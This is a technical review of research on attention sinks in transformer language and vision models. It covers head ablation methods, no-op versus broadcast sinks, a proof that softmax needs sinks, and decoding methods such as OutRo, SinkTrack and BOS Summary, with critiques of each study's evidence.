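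Every head still runs while the model reads the prompt, so these results don't show that 60% of heads are unnecessary. Reading the prompt normally also produces the first token of the answer, so a one-token answer wouldn't test the skipping. Models can also stay accurate on long-context benchmarks after other large cuts, so good accuracy isn't specific evidence that sink heads are idle. For example, H2O, which keeps only recent tokens and those with the most accumulated attention, scored 50.6 on LongBench with Llama-3.1-8B while using 40% of the cache.

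### Similar sink scores, opposite effects

The clearest evidence against treating all sink heads as redundant comes from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, sound and text together. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) removed individual heads and tested the model on questions about whether sound misleads it about what is in a video, and whether the video misleads it about what can be heard. They highlight six heads.

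| Head | Sink score | Change when sound may mislead | Change when video may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 3 | 0.76 | +0.88% | +0.48% |
| Layer 18, head 12 | 0.66 | +0.26% | +0.87% |
| Layer 11, head 6 | 0.70 | +0.62% | +0.09% |
| Layer 24, head 10 | 0.78 | −3.43% | −0.48% |
| Layer 16, head 14 | 0.88 | −2.55% | −0.13% |
| Layer 14, head 12 | 0.75 | −1.32% | −0.44% |

The head with the highest sink score in the table is one of the most harmful to remove. Yoo and colleagues also list an overall change for each head, as large as −3.91%, but they add the two changes instead of averaging them, which overstates the effect.

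The gains are all below one point and could easily be noise, especially since the examples can be picked from hundreds of heads. The largest losses are harder to explain as noise. They also fall mostly on one type of question, as you would expect from a head that matters only for certain tasks.

Yoo and colleagues conclude that the sink's value vector carries functional information. The head ablations can't establish this, because ablating a head also removes the information it takes from ordinary tokens. The head with a sink score of 0.88 still gives other tokens 12% of its attention on average, and it may give them much more at the few positions where it matters.

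### A decoding method built on the sink's value

Yoo and colleagues base their argument about the value vector more on how attention works in these models. In effect, they treat the sink as a broadcast sink, whose value vector acts like a bias shared by most positions. They argue that this vector points in a useful direction despite being short, and that strengthening its influence should help. Their decoding method, OutRo, strengthens that influence in four steps.

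1. In each layer, find the sink tokens by their massive activations, and average their value vectors in each head. Call the result v.
2. At every other position, take the head's output o and measure its cosine similarity c with v.
3. Add more of the component of o that lies along v, then rescale the result to the original length of o. Before rescaling, the new output is

o + γ · g · (o · v / |v|²) · v

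where γ sets the strength and g = tanh(max(c, 0) / 0.1). The gate g is zero if o points away from v, and close to one if they are even moderately aligned.

4. In one early layer, let the sink attend to the whole prompt, including tokens that come after it.

OutRo can rotate a head's output by a large angle. With γ = 3, the setting for Qwen2.5-Omni, an output at 60 degrees to v moves to about 23 degrees. OutRo changes the output's direction but keeps its length the same, whereas ZeroTuning mostly changes its size.

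OutRo raised average accuracy on seven sets of questions about videos by 0.4 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.8 for the 7-billion version and 0.3 for video-SALMONN2+. It improved 20 of the 21 scores and left the other unchanged. But Yoo and colleagues chose γ for each model by comparing benchmark results, which could account for some of these small gains. When they tested the rotation alone with random sampling and five seeds, average accuracy rose in six of eight comparisons and fell slightly in the other two.

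The method also helped on GSM8K, a text-only benchmark. Over five seeds, accuracy rose from 59.0% to 61.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 76.0% to 77.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

As a control, they rotated outputs towards the value vectors of random video, audio or text tokens, and towards each head's mean. All of these lowered accuracy, by up to 34 points for the mean. This suggests that the sink's direction is special, but the controls match only the output's length, not the angle of rotation. A head's outputs may already be close to its mean, in which case the gate would be fully open and the edit would make them nearly identical. A fairer control would rotate the outputs by the same angle towards each target.

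### Zero, mean or resampled output

How important a head appears also depends on what replaces its output. The simplest replacement is zero. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many inputs, and resampling uses its output on another randomly chosen input.

Suppose a head's average output is the vector μ, and its outputs vary around μ with a total variance of σ². The average squared change to the residual stream is then

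- |μ|² + σ² with zero
- σ² with the mean
- 2σ² with a resampled output.

Zeroing a head therefore removes both the constant part of its output and the part that depends on the input.

| Head | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes nearly the same vector everywhere (length of μ = 3, σ² = 1) | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Writes nothing at nine positions in ten, and a fixed vector of length 10 at the tenth | 10 | 9 | 18 |

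Zeroing the broadcasting head changes the residual stream as much as zeroing the selective head. Mean ablation shows that the broadcasting head's output is mostly constant, so an engineer could replace that head, but not the selective one, with a fixed vector and lose little.

Ranking the two heads by the average length of their output is misleading. The average is 1 for the selective head and about 3 for the broadcasting head, so the selective head would count as less active under Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' best score.

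Mean ablation and resampling also have problems. At positions where the selective head normally writes nothing, mean ablation adds a vector of length 1. Resampling adds nothing nine times in ten and a vector of length 10 otherwise. Unlike mean ablation, resampling uses outputs that the head really produces, but in the wrong context.

Sok and colleagues zeroed heads without adding back their mean output, a correction that some pruning methods make. They left it out to compare ways of choosing heads without corrections. Some of the loss in GSM8K performance could therefore come from removing these constant vectors, and restoring the means would show how much.

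### How later layers can hide or exaggerate a loss

A useful head can look unnecessary when it is the only one switched off. Suppose two heads both find the same name earlier in a text, and the model needs only one of them. Removing either head leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both makes the model fail. A later head could also take over only when the first one is missing, because removing the first head changes the residual stream that every later layer reads, and so changes the later head's queries.

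Conversely, if two heads' outputs normally cancel, the pair contributes nothing, but removing one head leaves the other's output in place. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that the output matrix can produce such cancellations because it sums all heads' contributions before they reach the residual stream.

There is evidence from retraining that changing some heads affects others. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, retrained 108 heads in BLOOM-1b7, an older multilingual model, while freezing all its other weights. Of about 200 untouched heads, 76 changed their average attention to the first token by more than 0.05. Because their weights were frozen, the change must have come from their inputs. This doesn't show that heads compensate when others are lost.

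An experimenter could measure compensation directly by removing the same head in two runs. In the first, the experimenter would hold the later layers' outputs at their values from the intact model, so that only the head's direct contribution was lost. In the second, the later layers would compute their outputs without the head. If performance fell more in the first run, the later layers would be compensating for the missing head.

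Compensation also means that the effect of removing several heads isn't the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one head with a high sink score hardly affected MMLU accuracy, but pruning at a ratio of 25% lowered it from 65.3% to 52.4%. Some of that loss may come from also removing heads with lower sink scores.

### Idle on this input, or never needed?

A head that is inactive on one input can still be essential on another. If a model needs a head for only one question in a hundred, permanently removing it lowers average accuracy by about one percentage point at most. An experimenter who accepts a loss of that size could discard the head, then make the same mistake with other heads that matter for different questions.

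Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that 12% of heads are inactive on single inputs, which doesn't imply that 12% of heads could be deleted. Liu and colleagues' method is safer than permanent pruning in this respect, because it can skip a group for one token and use it again for the next. It can still make a mistake if the similarity between a query and the first token's key doesn't indicate that the head is needed.

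A head that can be switched off might still become useful with more training. Schallon argues that BLOOM's sink heads are stuck rather than redundant. In four BLOOM models, 31% to 44% of heads sent most of their attention to the first token. After Schallon gave such heads new random weights and trained them in two rounds, 379 of the 384 heads in BLOOM-1b7 no longer attended mainly to a sink.

That doesn't mean the model improved, because perplexity fell from 17.0 to 15.1 on the training text but rose from 21.5 to 28.8 on separate prompts. A version trained on general web text did improve on other text from the same collection, where perplexity fell from 32.4 to 29.3, but ordinary fine-tuning on web text might have done the same. Restarting a set of mostly healthy heads as well lowered perplexity on the training text further, so the gains on that text don't depend on the heads having been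 stuck.

Schallon's explanation also gets BLOOM's distance penalties backwards. BLOOM lowers each logit by a penalty that grows with distance, at a different rate in each head. Schallon attributes the sinks to steep penalties in the later-numbered heads, but the formula gives those heads the gentlest ones. In a layer with 16 heads, the penalty on a first token 100 positions back is about 71 in the first head and only 0.4 in the last. The heads with sinks are therefore mostly those that penalize the first token least.

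### The sink score as a measure of importance

One problem with the sink score is that it measures attention to the first token, which may not be the sink. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token, and OLMo-2 often uses a later token as well as the first. To flag 15% of OLMo-2-Instruct's heads on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the threshold for first-token attention to 0.077. Some of the heads they zeroed were therefore not sink heads in any usual sense, so the poor result for OLMo-2 is weak evidence about heads with strong sinks. In Qwen2.5-14B, which does use the first token, the sink score identified more inactive heads than any other score, at 11.0%.

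The score also depends on the input. Qwen2.5-7B had a few heads with scores above 0.8 on ordinary web text but almost none on MMLU, where the prompts are usually longer. Sok and colleagues also expect all the scores to be low in a model that gives heads another way to discard spare attention, such as an extra constant in the softmax denominator, even if some heads are redundant.

A high sink score therefore justifies testing a head, but not deleting it. The test should remove all the candidate heads together, compare replacing their outputs with zeros to replacing them with their mean, and include tasks where the model must generate more than one token. Results for each task matter more than the average, which can hide a large loss on one task.

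## Does a sink matter for the value it carries or for the attention it absorbs?

In the vision transformers that Fesser and colleagues tested, some sinks matter only for the attention they absorb, while others also matter for the value they pass on. They trained tiny models to form each kind of sink, found a way to distinguish them, and then applied the same edits to pretrained models. The evidence from language models is more scattered, but most of it suggests that sinks matter for the attention they absorb.

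### No-op and broadcast sinks

A no-op sink and a broadcast sink both appear as one bright column on an attention map, but the no-op sink's value vector is near zero, while the broadcast sink's has an ordinary norm.

Fesser and colleagues prove that a strong sink can produce a no-op only if its value is short. Suppose a group of positions each give the sink at least 1 − ε of their attention, and the head's output at those positions has a length of at most δ. If the longest value vector has length V, then

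length of the sink's value ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

The other tokens hold at most ε of the attention, so they can contribute at most εV, which is too little to cancel a long sink value. If the output is limited to δ = 0.01V and the sink holds 0.99 of the attention, the length of its value can be at most 2% of V. This bound rises to 26% of V when the sink holds 0.8 of the attention, and at 0.5 it exceeds V and no longer constrains the value. The bound is therefore useful only for very strong sinks.

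A broadcast sink is recognisable because the matrix of the head's outputs, with one row per position, has a rank close to one. If every position attends almost entirely to the sink, each row is roughly the sink's value times that position's attention weight, so the rows are all roughly multiples of one vector. Adding the same vector to every token does not change the differences between tokens, so a broadcast need not cause over-mixing.

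### A head trained to stay silent

For the no-op task, Fesser and colleagues trained a single head on sequences of 32 random vectors. A fixed direction splits the tokens into two sides. At each position, the head has to output zero if the token is on one side and reproduce the token if it is on the other, so a head that always outputs zero can't solve the task.

Training produced a sink with a value near zero in every run tested. The sink formed fastest when the head had to output zero on about half the tokens, but it also formed when that share was only a tenth. It formed even when the head only had to weaken its output instead of zeroing it.

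They then trained a variant with the same dedicated token at the start of every input. Positions that needed a no-op gave this token 99.3% of their attention, and the others gave it 1.2%. Its value vector was about 1/125 as long as an ordinary token's.

| Edit | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 |
| Use the sink's value from another input | 0.019 |
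| Give the sink an ordinary token's value | 0.500 |
| Remove attention to the sink and renormalise | 0.144 |

The swap between inputs is not really a test, because the dedicated token never changes. Its value in this one-layer model is therefore the same for every input, and the edit replaced a vector with itself. Zeroing the value is more informative, because it shows that the sink passes on nothing the task needs. Substituting an ordinary value does damage, so the model does not ignore whatever arrives by this route.

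Removing attention to the sink without renormalising would have exactly the same effect as zeroing its value, which does no harm. The whole rise in error in the last row must therefore come from renormalisation, which multiplies the other tokens' weights by about 140 at a typical no-op position. This sink matters to the model because it keeps attention off the other tokens.

### A model trained to broadcast

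In the broadcast task, a two-layer model has to find the source token, which is the one that points furthest along a fixed direction, and add a rotated copy of it to every position. The source token's position varies between inputs. In the model Fesser and colleagues used for interventions, both layers gave the source token more than 90% of their attention.

| Edit | Error, layer 1 edited | Error, layer 2 edited |
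|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Set the source's value to zero | 4.365 | 3.073 |
| Remove attention to the source and renormalise | 0.589 | 2.269 |
| Use the source's value from another input | 0.102 | 1.949 |
| Set an ordinary token's value to zero | 0.055 | 0.049 |

Replacing the sink's value at layer 2 with its value from another input moved every position towards the answer for that other input, and the error against that answer fell from 1.91 to 0.23. Swapping in an ordinary token's value from the other input changed the output by about as much but left the error at 2.12. The layer-2 sink therefore carries specific content.

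In layer 1, zeroing the source's value does even more harm than in layer 2, but replacing it with a value from another input does hardly any, and replacing it with an ordinary token's value raises the error only to 0.26. The later computation seems to need some value of the usual kind from layer 1, but not this particular one. Zeroing values alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that layer 1 is the main carrier of the message.

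### The same tests in pretrained vision transformers

DINOv2 has both kinds of sink. In its largest version, Fesser and colleagues found one cluster of sinks in the early and middle layers, with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and another in deeper layers, with value vectors of ordinary length and outputs of rank close to one. The sink was usually the CLS token in early layers and an image patch in later ones. Whether a sink formed also depended on the head. In the next largest version, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never had one.

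A version trained with registers still had both clusters. The registers took over most of the sink attention. Most of the resulting sinks were no-ops, and a smaller group were broadcasts.

For the interventions, they edited sinks of each kind in pretrained encoders and measured how far the final patch representations moved.

| Edit | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the value to zero | Little change | Large change |
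| Use the head's mean sink value | Little change | Much smaller change than with an ordinary value |
| Use the sink's value from another image | Little change | Much smaller change than with an ordinary value |
| Give the sink an ordinary value | Large change | Large change |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large change | Large change |

The no-op column matches the toy result. The swap between images is a fair test here because a patch or CLS token can draw information from the rest of the image. These sinks need a small value and a lot of attention.

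The results in the broadcast column show that not all sinks are empty. They also count against the idea that broadcast sinks collect information about an image and distribute it, since substituting the value from another image works nearly as well. In the heads tested, broadcast sinks behave more like layer 1 of the toy model than like layer 2. A vector that hardly depends on the image works like a bias. The large change after removing attention is weaker evidence, because that edit removes the value and scales up the other tokens at the same time.

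These tests measure changes in patch representations rather than accuracy, so they don't show how much either kind of sink matters for recognition.

Fesser and colleagues also trained four encoders from scratch to see how sinks change when a model has other ways to perform the same functions. One encoder, with a gate that could turn down each head's output directly, had no detectable no-op sinks, compared with 0.25 per image in the ordinary encoder. This fits the view that heads use no-op sinks when they have no direct way to turn down their output. But broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. Adding a separate pathway for shared information, with a penalty on sharing it through attention, reduced them to 0.53. The fall in no-op sinks is fragile evidence. Under a stricter definition, which requires every position to give the sink at least half its attention, the ordinary encoder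 had only 0.02 per image. Each design was also trained only once.

### Value and attention in language models

The swap test doesn't work on the first token of a language model if that token is always the same start marker. Its value is then the same for every text, so it can't carry any information about the input. We don't yet know whether the model depends on that constant value.

Fu and colleagues set the first token's value to zero and report a negligible loss of performance. Yoo and colleagues made nearly the opposite edit in two models that process video and sound. They zeroed the largest entry of the sink's key, which greatly reduced the attention the sink received but left its value unchanged. On two sets of questions about videos, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 65.8% to 61.3% and from 54.1% to 48.6%. The accuracy of video-SALMONN2+ fell from 56.7% to 51.1% and from 51.7%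 to 37.8%, and zeroing ten entries lowered its accuracy on the second set to 25.9%.

Together, these results look like the no-op pattern, though they come from different models and tasks. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the sink's key carries functional information, which is true in the sense that it guides where the heads attend. The edit does not support their further claim that the sink's value matters.

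Their better evidence for that claim is the small gain from rotating head outputs towards the sink's value. The rotation also shifted attention from the sink towards the video and audio tokens. They suggest that heads attend to the sink partly because this adds its constant vector to their outputs, and attend to it less when the rotation supplies that vector directly. This is possible, but the rotation also changes the states from which later layers compute their queries, which alone could shift the attention.

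### A task that softmax can't do without a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* supports the view that a sink matters for the attention it absorbs, using a proof about a simple task. Each input in the task begins with a BOS token and has one trigger token at a random later position. Three entries of each token's vector mark whether it is BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token. The remaining entries hold random content, except in BOS, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens after BOS, up to and including the trigger, and at every other position it must output zero.

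Ran-Milo chose this task because some real heads behave similarly. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to BOS.

The theorem assumes one softmax layer with one head, and content drawn independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density. Error here means the worst-case error over all inputs and positions. For any ε and δ above zero, there is an error level η such that every model with error at most η will, with probability at least 1 − δ, give BOS at least 1 − ε of the attention at all non-trigger positions.

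The proof works by contradiction.

1. Suppose an ordinary token gets a noticeable share of attention at a position where the output must be zero. Its value must then be close to zero.
2. A token's value doesn't depend on whether a trigger follows. If this happens often enough, there must be two tokens, z and z′, that differ clearly in content but both have values near zero.
3. Put each of them between BOS and the same trigger. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by (z − z′)/2.
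4. The model gets almost nothing from z or z′, so its two outputs can differ only in how much of the trigger's own value they contain. It can't match both targets.

The only solution is to put the attention on BOS. The value of BOS must also be near zero, because BOS has to output zero when it attends to itself. The theorem is therefore about no-op sinks, which absorb attention but add almost nothing to the output.

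ReLU attention doesn't need a sink here because its weights don't have to sum to one. The trigger's query can give every token after BOS a score of one, while every other query gives scores of zero. Dividing by the number of tokens after BOS turns the trigger's output into the required average, and the other positions output exactly zero. BOS gets no attention. Ran-Milo notes that the proof needs only two properties of softmax: the weights must always add up to at least some positive constant, and adding a token must never raise another token's weight.

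For models with several layers, the result is much weaker: it guarantees a strong sink in at least one layer, at one or more non-trigger positions. These models also consist of attention alone, without the residual stream or feed-forward blocks of a real transformer.

The restriction to one head matters too, because two heads can solve the task without a sink. In one construction, heads A and B both average the tokens after BOS, but B's values have the opposite sign, so their outputs cancel and the layer writes nothing. At the trigger, B instead attends to BOS, whose value is zero, so A's average gets through. With large enough logits, the error is arbitrarily small and, among positions after BOS, only the trigger gives BOS more than a trace of attention. Ran-Milo trained a model with two heads per layer, and it still formed strong sinks in every head. Training may favour sinks because such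 an exact cancellation is hard to learn.

The theorem also gives no value for η. A small output may be enough for a head in a large model to do its job, in which case its attention on BOS need not be close to one. A head that adds a constant by default is doing a different task. The proof therefore explains why a sink is a natural solution for heads that must often output almost nothing, but whether a given head is one of them must be shown separately.

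### One minus the sink weight as a gate

In Fu and colleagues' account, a sink with attention weight a scales the head's output by one minus a, so it can reduce the output partially as well as fully. They point out that some newer models build in such a control explicitly. GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, which acts like a sink with no value vector. Qwen3-Next computes a gate between zero and one from the hidden state and multiplies each head's output by it.

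In an ordinary model, suppose the sink has a logit of 5 and nine other tokens have logits of 1. The gate, 1 − a, where a is the sink's attention weight, is then 0.14. If one of the nine matches the query and its logit rises to 6, the gate rises to 0.74. On this account, the sink affects the output only through the attention it absorbs, and its value only has to add little to the output.

Under the same formula, the gate also rises with the number of other tokens, which an explicit gate doesn't do. With 900 other tokens at a logit of 1, the gate would be 0.94, although none of them matches the query any better than before. To keep its output small in a long text, a head has to raise the sink's logit or lower all the others.

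Fu and colleagues score each head's contribution by its average gate. The gate is 1 − a in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and the explicit gate in a Qwen3-Next model. In all three models they find that some heads score high and many score low, a pattern they call head collapse and note grows during training. Where the gate is 1 − a, the score is one minus the sink score, so it has the same weaknesses as that measure. It also assumes that the sink's value adds nothing to the head's output. A head that broadcasts a constant from its sink would score low even though it adds a lot to the residual stream.

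In a model with a built-in sink parameter, the first token can still draw attention as well. Fu and colleagues, who include DeepSeek-V4 among such models, saw no first-token sink in the attention maps they plotted for them, but nothing in the formula prevents one. If the parameter takes 0.3 of the attention and the first token 0.5, the other tokens share 0.2, while a gate calculated from the parameter alone would be 0.7, so one would have to measure both in each model. Xiao and colleagues' small model with an extra 1 in its softmax denominator also collapsed without its first tokens, so a built-in sink doesn't always free a model from depending on them.

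### Writing the prompt into the first token

If later tokens keep attending to BOS, perhaps it could carry useful information to them. *SinkTrack* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026) tried this to keep models from losing track of an image or an instruction during a long answer.

Their simplest version replaced BOS's value vector in the cache with an average of the image features or prompt embeddings, and the models produced meaningless text. This resembles the most damaging edit in the toy task, which gave a no-op sink an ordinary value. In both cases, the probable reason is that a head that gives BOS most of its attention would add a large vector at nearly every position. But the averaged features also had not passed through the head's value matrix, so they may have been the wrong kind of vector as well as too long. Rescaling them to the length of the original value would have helped to separate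 these two explanations.

A gentler version blended the features into BOS's hidden state and worked better, but someone had to tune the strength by hand. The final method, SinkTrack, works while the model reads the prompt:

1. At every fifth layer, BOS attends to the image features or prompt embeddings instead of to itself.
2. All other tokens attend as usual to the original sequence.
3. The updated BOS state and the other tokens' states go on to the next layer together.

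Liu and colleagues describe the first step as adaptive, since BOS's query can pick out relevant features. The query can't do this when the features are averaged into a single vector, because softmax gives a single key a weight of one whatever the query is. They later dropped the averaging after finding that the gains shrank in long dialogues.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | SinkTrack |
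|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.7 | 39.1 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.6 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.6 | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57.1 | 65.8 | 66.4 |

These are average accuracies on four image benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also report a 21.6-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD 2.0, where the model must recognise questions that a passage doesn't answer.

SinkTrack's gains are large only where the baseline is weak. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 53% on the yes-or-no questions of POPE when it answered directly, barely better than guessing. The headline result was a rise from 44.1% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the reasoning benchmark M3CoT. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) did not reproduce this gain in *BOS Summary*. In their rerun, SinkTrack scored 62.7%, close to its original result, but the step-by-step prompt alone scored 63.0%. Much of the original gain may therefore have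 come from repairing badly formed answers.

### Letting BOS read the prompt

Zhu and colleagues were testing their own method, BOS Summary, which needs no outside features. It lifts the causal mask for BOS alone, at one layer, while the model reads the prompt. BOS then attends to the whole prompt, adds the result to its hidden state, and passes it on through its keys and values in later layers. Text generation proceeds as normal. For each model and benchmark, they chose the layer using a tenth of the questions and tested on the rest. The table shows average scores over four benchmarks in each row, and all the methods use a step-by-step prompt.

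| Model and type of benchmark | Prompt alone | ZeroTuning | SinkTrack | BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | 72.6 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 77.3 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, images | 67.0 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, images | 72.7 | 71.5 | 71.2 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 56.2 | 56.8 | 57.3 | 60.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, text | 68.0 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 70.8 |

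BOS Summary beats the prompt alone in every row, by 1.2 to 4.7 points. About 60% of Llama's gain comes from two reading benchmarks, RACE and QuAC, where the step-by-step prompt had made the model worse. BOS Summary scored 0.7 points higher than answering directly on RACE and 2.9 points lower on QuAC.

The results for the two rival methods, ZeroTuning and SinkTrack, look odd. The search for ZeroTuning's factor included 1, which changes nothing, so the method should rarely do much worse than the prompt alone. Yet on M3CoT with Qwen3-VL-8B it scored 59.2%, against 65.9% for the prompt alone. ZeroTuning and SinkTrack are also very different edits, but their averages are within half a point of each other in every row. Zhu and colleagues state that all methods shared the same prompts and settings, but these results suggest that something else differed between those two sets of runs and the prompt-only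 runs. Such a difference could be as large as the gains.

Lifting the mask at different layers gave nearly the same accuracy over much of the model's depth. The paper presents this as a sign of robustness, but the gain may not come from the summary in BOS. The last layer can serve as a control, because no later layer reads BOS and so lifting the mask there can't affect the answer. If accuracy there were as high as elsewhere, the gain would have to come from something other than the summary.

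### Can the first token carry content, or did it already?

Neither method shows that the first token (BOS) already carried information about the prompt. The causal mask prevents it from doing so, and Zhu and colleagues confirm that its normal state hardly varies between inputs. After their edit, it varies a great deal. They took 500 inputs and tried to match each edited BOS state to the average state of the other tokens from the same input. The match was right for up to 68% of inputs in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, against 0.2% by chance. So BOS can hold enough information to identify a prompt, although this doesn't prove that later tokens use it.

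BOS Summary also changes how much attention BOS absorbs. Its share fell by 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B. In the Gemma models most of the freed attention went to the image, and in Qwen3-VL to the question and instructions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the change in value or the change in attention raises the scores. Llama gained the most with the smallest shift in attention, which suggests that the value is responsible, but the models also answered different kinds of questions.

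Yoo and colleagues had tried nearly the same thing as part of OutRo, with much less effect. They let sinks attend to later tokens from the layer where the sink first appears up to the second-to-last layer. The sinks' outputs stayed almost identical until the last layer, and accuracy rose by only 0.09 to 0.25 points. One likely reason is that massive activations already dominate a sink's hidden state in those layers, so anything added from the prompt is small by comparison. An edit made before the massive activations form could have a much larger effect and might even prevent them, which would also explain the sharp fall in attention to BOS in Qwen3-VL.

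Fesser and colleagues' swap would separate the effect of content from the effect of attention here. One could let BOS attend to a different prompt of the same kind, then use the resulting keys and values while the model answers the original question. If accuracy still rose, the summary's content would not be the cause. One could also keep BOS's original keys and change only its values, or the reverse.

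Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that models can at least learn to use the channel. They trained three models with LoRA on two question sets, both with and without BOS Summary. The models scored higher with BOS Summary in all six cases, by 0.7 to 3.1 points.
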